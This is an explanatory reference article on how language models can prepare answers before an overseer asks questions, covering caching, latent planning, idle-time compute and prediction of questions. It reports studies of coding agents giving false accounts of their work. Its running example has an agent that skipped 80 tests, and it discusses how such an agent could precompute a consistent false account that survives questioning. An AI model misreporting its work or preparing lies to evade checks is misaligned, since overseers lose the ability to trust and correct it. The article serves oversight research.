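# Models that prepare answers before an overseer asks the questions

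## What it means to answer before being asked

Preparation is computation that a language model performs on material it already has, before it knows what anyone will ask, and that helps it answer later. Most preparation is routine engineering. For example, an assistant that works through a company's sales figures overnight can answer a manager's question faster in the morning. Preparation also matters for oversight, because people often judge a model's work by asking about it, and a model whose report is false may have had time to work out answers that fit the report before the questions begin.

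### How a language model reads and answers

A language model reads text in order as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it performs a fixed amount of computation and stores the intermediate results, which the computation at later tokens can use but not change. To answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

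When a document comes before a question about it, the model processes the whole document and stores information about it before receiving the question.

A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal state as it completed a rhyming couplet. They found candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", before the model began the second line, though they had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed the part of the internal state representing "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". This is a small and harmless case of a model computing something before it has to write it.

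### Why an overseer asks questions

The overseer is the person, program or weaker model that questions a model to judge its work or its honesty. Inspecting the work itself would be better, but the overseer often cannot. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) start with tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the human to find. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of work becomes a problem much earlier, while experts could still understand each piece if they had time to read it. They cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of those companies' new code.

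So the overseer usually reads a report. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands with little supervision, typically finish a task by describing what they did, and that description is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports from real development sessions with records of the work, and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Users notice some of these errors. Of the complaints classified in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% concerned agents that misreported their own actions, though this figure does not measure how often agents misreport.

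Asking questions is an easy way to test a report, but some questions can establish more than others. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, borrow a model from theoretical computer science in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier chooses what to check. They count an answer as evidence only if the check had a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the prover replied. In their example, an organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts. The organizer picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check finds one with probability at least 1/J. Asking the model to explain the schedule may help the organizer decide where to look, but it doesn't raise that guaranteed minimum.

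It makes sense to be strict about a model's explanations because they may not describe what it did. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but their tools found no trace of one inside the model. Claude produced that explanation by the same process as the rest of its text.

### Notation

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, supply most of the symbols. They split what a model receives into a context c, such as a code repository, and a question q about it. Here c covers everything the model has been given or has done before the question arrives, so for an agent it includes the agent's own actions. Preparation is a process S that takes the context and produces a new one:

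S(c) → c'

When the question comes, the model applies an answering process T to the question and the prepared context, and produces an answer a:

T(q, c') → a, under a compute budget b

The budget b limits how much computation the model may spend between receiving the question and finishing its answer. Without preparation the model would have to compute T(q, c) from scratch, and an equally good answer might need a larger budget B. The saving grows with the number of questions, because one c' can serve all of them. If preparation uses an amount s of computation and the overseer asks n questions, the total is s + nb with preparation and nB without it, so preparation reduces the total once n(B − b) exceeds s. Lin and colleagues ran S as written text between a user's messages, and found that it helped most when the question was easy to predict from the context.

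Oversight needs one more symbol. The overseer draws q from a question distribution D, which gives the probability of each possible question. The model need not know D exactly to prepare for it. If K is the set of questions for which c' lets the model answer within budget b, then

coverage = the probability that a question drawn from D falls in K

If an overseer always picks from the same ten questions, each equally likely, and the model has prepared for seven, coverage is 0.7. Coverage would rise to 1 if the overseer dropped the other three, even if the model prepared nothing more. The idea is weaker when b is large, because a model with enough time to think after the question can work out much of what it didn't prepare.

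### Where preparation can sit

A model that prepares an answer has to store it until it is useful, either in its weights, in the internal state it builds while reading, or in written notes. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the memory of AI agents in nearly the same way, into parametric, latent and token-level memory.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Preparation in the weights mostly happens before the conversation. A model trained on many work reports followed by questions about them will have learned general ways to answer such questions, whatever the report. Developers can also train specific material into the weights. *MAPLE* (2026), which describes a memory design for agents, gives the example of a small add-on set of weights tuned to one user's preferences, and notes that nobody can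 simply read what this set contains.

The internal state consists of the results the model stores at each token. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) gave the name pre-caching to computing something that is useless at the current token because it will be useful later. Alternatively, what helps at the current token may happen to help later too. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that this overlap accounts for more of Gemma 2's ability to predict tokens ahead than pre-caching does. Either way, the results are already stored when the question arrives. They are hard for an overseer to examine and usually vanish when the session ends.

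Written notes are ordinary text, such as a summary, a list of likely questions with answers, or a progress file saved from one session for the next. An overseer with access can read, correct or delete them. This makes notes the easiest of the three places to inspect, but finding nothing wrong in them does not rule out other prepared answers in the weights or the internal state.

### Honest preparation and false accounts

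Anticipating a question is not itself a sign of deceit. *Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference* (2026) describes a nightly job that reruns the previous day's fifty most common queries on fresh data, so the answers are ready when staff ask again. In *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026), a model uses the pause before a user responds to predict several plausible replies and draft a response to each. Both systems prepare answers to save time, but a deceptive model would prepare for questioning in the same way. An overseer who treated quick, fluent answers as suspicious would mostly suspect honest models.

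Preparation is honest when the answers it leads to agree with what happened in c, and it is preparation of a false account when c' contains or implies answers that contradict c. This definition does not depend on motive. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) also leaves motive out, counting an agent as overclaiming when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that the evidence in its own context contradicts. An investigator can apply that test to a transcript without a theory of what the model wanted.

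The drawback of leaving motive out is that mistakes and lies fall into the same category. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The correct total was 10. When the user asked how the number had jumped, the agent listed the directory, counted again and corrected both its answer and the project's state file. If nobody had asked, an agent in a later session could have read 14 in that file and repeated it in good faith.

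That agent retracted its false number at the first question, which is what an overseer would hope for from an honest mistake. We can't infer that agents generally do so, because Yang and colleagues built their collection of such cases only from exchanges in which the agent admitted the error.

### Consistency checks and debate

A consistency check tests whether two or more answers can all be true together. In an example from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Using such checks to catch lies also requires the assumption, stated in the paper, that it is easier for a model to be consistent when it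 is telling the truth.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which they think needs to be established by experiment in each setting. Some later versions let a debater cross-examine a separate copy of its opponent.

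### An agent that skipped 80 tests

In the example used throughout, a developer asks an agent to run a suite of 200 software tests, one after another. The agent reports that it ran all 200 at 3 seconds each. In fact it ran only 120, at 3 seconds each, and skipped the other 80. The overseer can ask about any single test, the total time, the cost or the failures. There is also a system log that the agent did not write and cannot change.

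| Subject of the question | What happened | What the report implies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests run | 120 | 200 |
| Total time | 360 seconds | 600 seconds |
| Cost, if proportional to time | the true cost | five thirds of the true cost |
| Any single test | 120 have a result, 80 have none | all 200 have a result |
| Failures | known for 120 tests | known for 200 tests |

Suppose the agent repeats that it ran 200 tests at 3 seconds each, then gives the true total time of 360 seconds. A consistency check catches the contradiction without the log, because 200 tests at 3 seconds each would take 600 seconds. If the agent instead gives a total of 600 seconds, its answers are consistent but still false. Only something outside the agent's account, such as the log, can then reveal the 240-second discrepancy.

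Reading every log in full would bring back the problem of volume, so a realistic overseer questions the agent and checks its answer against the few relevant log lines. The overseer also has to find the right lines. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported its fix as "deployed and healthy" in production based on a genuine health check of the previous version of the software.

Smyth and colleagues have measured something close to this example. They gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough to read in full, and used the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in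 the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates should not be generalized to all agents. Nobody questioned the agents after they reported, so the experiment did not test how well their false reports would withstand questioning.

That depends partly on what the agent does between finishing its report and receiving a question. It could invent results for the 80 skipped tests and work out a total time and cost to match. An honest agent could instead index its 120 real results, which would help it answer faster and make fewer mistakes that an overseer might take for lies. The rest of this reference examines when preparation helps a dishonest model and when it helps the overseer.

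## Preparation inside the network while it reads

When a question follows a long context, the model has already processed the context, and the question cannot change the results of that processing. This limits how much a model can prepare without written notes.

### Causal attention and the key-value cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer updates that vector in two steps. First, an attention step brings in information from other tokens. Then a small network transforms each token's vector separately.

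For the attention step, the layer computes three more vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares the query of token i with the key of each token j, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted average of the values to token i's vector:

update to token i = sum of w_ij × v_j over all j ≤ i, with w_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

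Here d is the length of the key vectors. The condition j ≤ i makes the attention causal, meaning that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In practice, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero. The keys and values of past tokens therefore never change, so software can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The model first runs over the whole input and fills the cache at every layer, a stage that *TokenGate* (2026) calls prefill. It then produces one token at a time, and each token reads the cache and adds its own entry. The paper calls this stage decode.

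Suppose the agent's context fills the first 10,000 tokens and the overseer's question comes next. The cache entries for those 10,000 tokens are the same whether the overseer asks about test 17 or about the total cost. In the earlier notation, prefill is a preparation process S, and the cached entries are the prepared context c'. The question's tokens can attend to c' but cannot change it. So c' helps with a question only if it is useful for many purposes or if the model anticipated something like that question. The context may contain hints, such as an instruction at the start that a reviewer will ask about failures, which can affect how the model processes everything after it.

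A delay before the question does not by itself let the model prepare further, because the network computes only when it processes tokens. If the model reads and writes nothing for an hour, the cache does not change.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training gives a model a reason to store things for later. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Because later tokens read the results stored at position i, the computation there affects more than one prediction. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the training signal accordingly:

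signal at position i = effect on the loss at i + sum of the effects on the losses at all later positions

The sum over later positions is what rewards a model for preparing.

Wu and colleagues had already used this split to test pre-caching against the alternative they called breadcrumbs, in which the features that serve the current prediction also happen to serve later ones. They trained models with the sum over later positions removed, which they called myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier results, but nothing in its training encourages it to compute a feature only for later use. The gap in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

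They began with an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. The model reads random numbers one at a time, and usually it only has to output the current number x. With probability p, it must instead output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small two-layer model can easily compute one sine per position as it reads, but computing all ten when the sum is required is much harder. The ordinary model learned to compute each sine on arrival, even at p = 0.01, where the chance that a given sine is never needed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. At that p, its scaled error was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Training can thus teach a model to prepare for a request that rarely comes, at least when preparing takes little compute and the request always has the same form.

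Ordinary text gave a much weaker result. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. The same architecture with no access to earlier tokens scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. Most of what this small model stored for later was breadcrumbs. In the Pythia family, pre-caching mattered more as models grew from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But those runs started from normally trained weights, so they don't show what a large model would learn under myopic training from the start.

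If predicting and preparing compete for the same computation, separating them should help. Monea and colleagues inserted an extra position after each input token to make the prediction, which left the input token's own cache entries free to serve later text. Loss fell by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. Part of that gain came from the additional computation, since the advantage over a control with the same extra step but no separation was about 0.02 at every size. The competition appears to be real but small, and it does not grow with model size up to 1.7 billion parameters.

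### How far ahead models plan

The best-known example of planning inside a network is Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhymes before it begins a line. The detailed account on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread reports finding planned words in about half the poems examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the researchers' tools may have missed the planning. When the researchers inserted the representation of "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the original couplet, intervening on the planned words had an effect only when done at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it, for instance by favoring a comparison beginning with "like".

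Researchers disagree about how common such preparation is, partly because they require different evidence. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal state, can often predict a coming word from that state even if the model never uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. In one of their tests, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and must choose "an" rather than "a" before it writes "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" reliably. When writing couplets, even that model often chose a rhyme early but didn't fit the rest of the line to it.

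Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested larger models by replacing the internal state at the line break with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. This made Gemma-3-27B produce the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. It had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although a probe could read the rhyme from their state at the line break. Those two models drew throughout on the last word of the first line, which they had to rhyme with. That word was still in the cache, so they didn't need a plan at the line break.

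By contrast, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls such planning universal, based on finding it in 23 open models, some with as few as 1 billion parameters. The researchers intervened at either the line break or the last word before it, whichever worked better. Intervening on the last word can change the rhyme even if the model doesn't plan there and only looks the word up later. This explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because in their experiments the words before the rhyme also led toward it more often than chance would predict. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) required evidence that a plan changed the intermediate words before counting it as planning, and found none when Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet. On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised.

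A model that can look up an answer after hearing an overseer's question may answer as well as one that prepared in advance. For example, if the context gives the result of test 17 in one place, the model can find it when asked. Preparation matters more when an answer combines many parts of the context.

Most measured plans are short. On general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that predictability fell steeply with distance when models generated random samples, though later tokens became easier to predict as the model's own output accumulated. How far ahead models plan also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text from an artificial grammar encoded mainly the next few tokens,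 while models trained to find paths encoded information about positions further ahead.

### When the question comes last

If a model anticipated every question while reading, rereading the text with the question known would not improve its answers. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) came close to testing this by sending the whole prompt twice, so that the model could use the question in the first copy when it read the context in the second. The researchers used seven models available in early 2025 and told them to answer without reasoning first. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and significantly reduced it in none.

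The largest reported gain came from a simple task in which the model read a list of 50 names and then had to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite succeeded 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. The names were all in its cache after the first reading, but it had evidently not stored their positions in a form it could use. Adding periods to make the prompt equally long did not help, so extra length does not explain the gains. Knowing the question during the second reading may not fully explain the gains either, because a second copy also lets the model use the later names when it processes the early ones.

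An overseer might mistake a gap in preparation for dishonesty. For example, an honest agent asked for the 143rd test it ran might fail because it didn't index the tests by number as it read, even though it could report any test by name.

Putting the question first does not always help. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice reading comprehension. Accuracy averaged 69.26% when the passage came before the question and answer options, but 54.54% when it came after them, little better than with no passage at all. When the options come first, the model processes them without having seen the passage and cannot revise its representations of them afterward. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Order made almost no difference in older models with bidirectional attention, which suggests that causal attention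 is responsible for the drop.

In the reverse case, where a model reads the context before the question, ordinary reading evidently prepares much of what the model needs to answer, without it having to predict the particular question. Ordinary reading prepares less for questions that require an unusual operation on the context, such as counting to the 25th item.

A model can make up for much of this by reasoning in writing after it sees the question. When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, repeating the prompt helped in 5 tests, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They note that such reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt, so the model already goes over them a second time, knowing the question. A large answering budget b therefore reduces the advantage of having prepared.

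### Reasoning without written steps

An overseer who reads everything a model writes can still miss preparation that stays in the internal state. The architecture limits how many sequential steps that preparation can take. In a standard transformer, each layer can use only what lower layers have computed for the current and earlier tokens. If each step needs the previous result, it must happen in a higher layer, so the chain ends at the top layer. A longer context allows more parallel computation but does not add layers. Writing a token lifts this limit because it feeds a result back into the bottom layer, but the overseer can also read that token.

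Trained models can perform far worse than their depth might suggest. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, and a smaller model that they trained on the test tasks. One task asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and another asks whether a path connects two points in a graph. Both models scored close to chance on these tasks when they answered without writing out steps.

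The researchers also used probes to look for the final answer while the models wrote out their reasoning. On the even-or-odd task, the probe for Qwen3-32B gave the right answer a probability of about 0.51 just after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, and 0.94 just after it had counted the last. The model worked out the answer as it wrote rather than having it from the start. On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often detect an answer within the first few tokens, but this early answer was less accurate than the model's direct answer without reasoning, so it looked more like an initial guess than a finished solution.

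*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how long written reasoning steps continue to influence a model's answer. On school mathematics problems, they did so until about 85% of the way through the reasoning, and on a logic benchmark until between 70% and 100%. On the logic benchmark, though, Gemma's later steps interfered with a correct answer it had already computed internally. Text that a model writes after reaching an answer is weaker evidence of how it got there than text it writes before.

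None of these studies measured preparation for an overseer's questions. The models completed poems, wrote code, solved puzzles or answered benchmark questions, and had no report to defend. Most were also much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, and several of the studies found more internal planning in larger models. The results suggest which questions call for preparation. The agent that skipped 80 tests can wait until it hears the question to support its false total time, because that takes only one multiplication, 200 × 3 = 600. An answer that requires a long chain of dependent steps is harder to prepare without visible reasoning.

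How much harder this is depends on the architecture, and future designs may pass more information forward without turning it into text. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a Google DeepMind measure of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something a person could interpret, such as written reasoning. Redwood proposes that AI companies disclose how much of this hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

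## Written preparation between questions

The limit on hidden reasoning does not apply when a model writes its preparation down. In idle-time compute, a model writes this preparation between interactions. The experiments on it measured whether preparation made answers more accurate, faster or cheaper. None of them gave the model a false report to defend, so they show how well models anticipate questions but are only indirect evidence of how well a model could use the same time to support a lie.

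### Rewriting the context

Lin and colleagues needed problems in which the context arrives before the question, so they split existing mathematics problems in two. The final sentence became the question q, and everything before it became the context c. They did this with 7,500 school-level word problems and 60 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

One context lists the toys that Sofia gets out for her brother: 33 building blocks, 5 stuffed animals, twice as many action figures as blocks and animals combined, 12 crayons, 9 pages of 13 stickers each, and 28 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 320. The original question is how many balls came in the tube. Before seeing it, a model can work out that there are 76 action figures and 117 stickers, that the listed items add up to 271, and that the tube holds 49 balls. The same notes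 contain most of the work needed to answer ten other questions that the researchers generated about this context, such as how many stickers there are.

In the preparation stage, the model received only the context, with an instruction to draw inferences that might be useful later. It could rewrite its notes up to ten times, and the last version became the prepared context c'. When the question arrived, the model answered from c' under a limited budget b. The researchers varied b by asking for shorter or longer answers. For reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, they mostly changed how long the model could reason. In the comparison condition, the same model first saw the context together with the question.

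With its notes, a model could match the comparison's accuracy using about a fifth as many tokens at answer time, on both sets of problems. OpenAI's o1 was an exception and gained little. More preparation raised accuracy further with a similar number of tokens at answer time, by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. However, five independently written sets of notes generally worked better than ten on the school problems.

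Lin and colleagues counted a token written at answer time as ten times as expensive as one written in advance, because fast responses cost more to provide. With this weighting, preparation lowers the total cost when 10n(B − b) exceeds s, in the earlier notation. The average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower with ten questions per context than with one. Preparation was harder to justify with only a few questions per context.

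The researchers tested whether these gains arose simply because the question at the end of a word problem is easy to guess. They gave the model only the context and had it guess the most likely question and answer that. It did much worse than the model that prepared notes and then saw the real question. Most of the benefit therefore came from intermediate results that the model could combine once it knew the question. The test isn't perfect, because the guessing model had to choose one question, while the notes could hold answers to several.

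The advantage of preparation disappeared when the model had plenty of time to answer. At the highest budgets on the school problems, the model without notes did slightly better. Lin and colleagues suspect that the notes distracted the model with irrelevant material. They saw the same reversal with a coding agent that had to add features to two software projects. The agent could prepare by exploring the code, using related past changes as a guide. At low budgets, preparation saved up to about a third of the answer-time tokens. At high budgets, the unprepared agent better identified which files to change, because the prepared agent tended to edit too many.

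### Predictable questions

Lin and colleagues expected preparation to help most when the question follows naturally from the context. They scored each question's predictability as the log probability that Llama 2 70B, an older open model, gave to its exact wording after reading the context. They then sorted the school problems into five equal groups by this score and compared accuracy with and without preparation in each group, at the lowest answering budget. Preparation improved accuracy more as the questions became more predictable, on both the easier and the harder version of the problems.

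One of the most predictable questions follows a description of a juggler's balls, some of them marked, and asks "How many marked balls are there in total?" One of the least predictable follows a description of two people walking to a grocery store and asks how much time they have left if they had already wasted 48 minutes getting coffee. A model could not have prepared for the 48 minutes, because that figure first appears in the question. It can still work out the length of the walk in advance and subtract once the question arrives.

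The five groups also differed in difficulty. The researchers note that the predictable questions were far simpler than the unpredictable ones, and notes may help more with simple questions even when nobody could have predicted them. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of predictability from the effect of simplicity.

Agents also have idle time during a task, while they wait for a search or a program to finish. *IdleSpec* (2026) reports that on a machine-learning engineering benchmark, tools ran for more than 12.5 times as long as the model reasoned. The researchers tried Lin and colleagues' method during such waits on research and tool-use tasks. Average accuracy rose from 30.9% to 31.0% for Gemma4-E4B and fell from 33.2% to 29.4% for Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty about what a tool will return. The method also used only 13.7% of the available idle time on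 one benchmark, which could explain a small gain but not a loss.

Their own method has the agent draft some plans that assume the tool will return something useful and others that assume it won't. Once the result arrives, the agent treats all of them as suggestions. This raised Gemma's average to 35.5% and Qwen's to 40.0%. Preparation can therefore work despite some uncertainty if it covers several possible results, though the agent then puts some effort into plans it will never need.

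### Choosing what to prepare

A model with a long context and limited idle time can't prepare for everything. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipate and Learn*, describe ProAct, an assistant that first predicts what the user will need and then decides which predictions deserve work. After each exchange, it uses the conversation and its stored memory to list possible needs. Each entry has a reason, a confidence level and a plan for finding the relevant information. ProAct drops predictions with confidence below 0.6 and scores the rest:

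S(z) = w_r r + w_g g + w_v v + w_τ τ

For a possible need z, r is its relevance to the user, g is the size of the gap in the assistant's knowledge, v is how much the answer would add to the assistant's memory, and τ is timeliness. The weights add up to 1 and default to 0.25 each. ProAct prepares for a need only if its score is at least 60 out of 100. In the researchers' example, a user schedules a project review for the next morning, and the assistant considers drafting slides for it. The four ratings are 95, 80, 90 and 95, so the score is 90 and the assistant goes ahead.

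ProAct then checks its memory, searches only for what is missing and writes a short document that records where each piece of evidence came from. It can show the document to the user immediately, keep it for a later reply or store it silently. Silent storage is closest to what an overseer would face, because the questioner would see only a quick, well-supported answer.

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct in 200 invented scenarios with a simulated user, who skipped any question that the assistant had already answered unprompted. ProAct met all essential needs in an average of 6.91 turns, 14.8% fewer than the 8.11 turns taken by the same assistant without idle-time work. The user had to ask something in 11.7% fewer turns, and the rate of unsupported claims fell from 13.2% to 9.5%.

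Prediction accounted for nearly all of the reduction in turns. A version that searched during idle time without predicting the user's needs reduced both turn counts by only about 1%, although it used an average of 69,800 tokens per scenario. ProAct used more, at 111,800 tokens, but it also did better when the researchers allowed both versions the same amount of searching. More searching helped ProAct anticipate more needs, but it didn't steadily reduce the user's effort.

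ProAct anticipated fewer than half (703 of 1,572) of the needs that the researchers had designed to be predictable. Anticipating more needs shortened conversations less than one might expect. A simpler assistant anticipated only 32 of the needs and still finished in 7.15 turns, partly because it could see the full list of relevant facts from the start.

Most assistants already in use are less ambitious. OpenClaw and Hermes, for example, run checks, reminders and automated tasks between conversations, but Hu and colleagues describe them as acting largely on schedules and instructions that users set. An overseer could at least check the schedule to see when such an assistant had a chance to prepare.

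### Study questions and stored answers

A model can write many practice questions instead of predicting the next question. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) had a model quiz itself about a long document, then used the resulting conversations to train a small replacement for the document's key-value cache. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the replacement until the model's next-token probabilities nearly matched those it gave with the full document in context.

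On average across several benchmarks with documents of 100,000 tokens or more, the small cache matched the quality of reading the whole document while using 38.6 times less memory. The practice conversations were essential, because a model using a small cache trained only on the document's text could recite the document perfectly but answered other kinds of questions badly. The people who prepare a cache don't know what users will ask, so it has to work for questions outside the practice set, and it largely did.

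This matters for oversight because an overseer can read the practice conversations, or remove them before questioning the model, but can't easily read the trained cache. *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, drops the written stage. Their model periodically makes several passes over its recent context, stores the result in quickly changing weights and then clears its cache. More passes improved its results, most of all on problems that needed deeper reasoning. A pause before the question could allow more hidden preparation in this kind of model, but not in a standard transformer. The tests were mainly small artificial tasks, plus one on mathematical reasoning.

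The most literal form of preparation is an answer table, which stores a separate answer for each expected question. In *Accelerating LLM Inference with Precomputed Query Storage*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) built one to save time. They sampled 200 documents from each of three question-answering datasets and had a model generate 150,000 question-answer pairs, discarding near-duplicates. When a new question closely resembled a stored one, the system returned the stored answer; otherwise, the model answered as usual.

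The share of questions with a match in the table directly measures coverage. It was 22.5% on one dataset, 11% on another and 8% on the third. A table generated without removing near-duplicates reached only 18%, 8% and 5%. A looser definition of a match raised coverage on the first dataset to 93%, but the answers' word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.57 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model scored 0.59 when it answered every question afresh. A table can therefore appear to cover almost every question by returning answers to slightly different ones, but an overseer who asks about exact details has a good chance of noticing.

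### Predicting a person's next message

How far this preparation can go depends on how predictable people are. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2,155 conversations between 1,058 people and various AI models, and asked the participants to note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. Three leading models of early 2026 then predicted each person's next message. Their predictions averaged 21.6 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the real message when the models saw only the conversation, and 30.6 when they also saw the private notes.

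These scores are low even though people mostly stayed on topic, with 57% of their messages extending or building on the previous task, so knowing the topic evidently isn't enough to predict the question. The improvement from the private notes suggests that an overseer is easier to predict when it explains its doubts in advance.

While building a benchmark of predictable questions for *OnePred*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such questions are uncommon. After removing low-quality conversations, they had a language model judge whether the user's final message could be inferred from what came before. It rejected about 80% of the conversations. On a public set of conversations that passed this and later checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro made three guesses per message, using a running summary of what the user seemed to want. The best of the three matched the user's exact intent in 16% of cases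 and came at least close to it in 38%. In another 37%, the best guess was at most slightly related to the real message.

Making more than three guesses barely raised the average score, which was 49.2 out of 100 with one guess, 50.7 with three and 50.9 with five. In *LLM-Driven Preference Data Synthesis for Proactive Prediction of the Next User Utterance*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict a user's next message and likewise found little or no benefit beyond four guesses, because the additional ones mostly repeated the same ideas. Their best version scored between 51 and 61 out of 100 on four sets of conversations, counting only the best of its four guesses.

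Information about the particular person helps more. In *Can We Predict the Next Question?*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that used a person's earlier questions and those of similar people. On legal questions it scored 0.45 out of 1, compared with 0.24 to 0.27 for ordinary language models. The improvement was much smaller on a set of Chinese task-oriented dialogues, where the system scored 0.26 and the ordinary models scored at most 0.22. In *Before You Say It* (2026), predictions based on patterns in someone's past conversations scored 0.597, compared with 0.463 for predictions made without those patterns, and the scores improved as more conversations accumulated. An overseer who has questioned the same assistant for months may therefore be much easier to anticipate than a new one.

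None of these scores measures coverage, and they are hard to compare across studies. On the same Chinese dialogues, Wang and colleagues gave general-purpose models scores between 37 and 44 out of 100, while Fu and colleagues gave similar models about half that. Letting each model submit four guesses explains part of the difference, and the two teams also used different test questions and scoring procedures. The people in these studies were ordinary users with their own goals. Someone checking a report probably asks a narrower range of questions, which would be easier to predict unless chosen at random.

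### How much 100 prepared answers cover

Coverage depends heavily on how often the overseer asks each question. If an overseer is equally likely to ask any of 10,000 questions, and the model has prepared answers to 100 of them, coverage is 1%, whichever 100 the model chose.

People usually ask some questions much more often than others. A common rough assumption is that frequency falls as 1/rank, so that the second most common question comes up half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. If the model has prepared the 100 most common questions, then

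coverage = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 5.19 / 9.79 ≈ 53%

The same 100 answers now cover more than half of the overseer's questions if the model knows which questions are common. If it picked 100 questions at random, it would still cover only 1% on average. Similarly, in Hu and colleagues' experiment, idle-time work helped little until the assistant directed it at likely needs.

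If the overseer independently draws five questions instead of one, the chance that the model has prepared for all of them falls from 53% to about 4% (0.53⁵).

| Answers prepared, most common first | One question covered, all equally likely | One question covered, frequency 1/rank | All five covered, all equally likely | All five covered, frequency 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 53% | 1 in 10 billion | 4% |
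| 1,000 | 10% | 76% | 1 in 100,000 | 26% |
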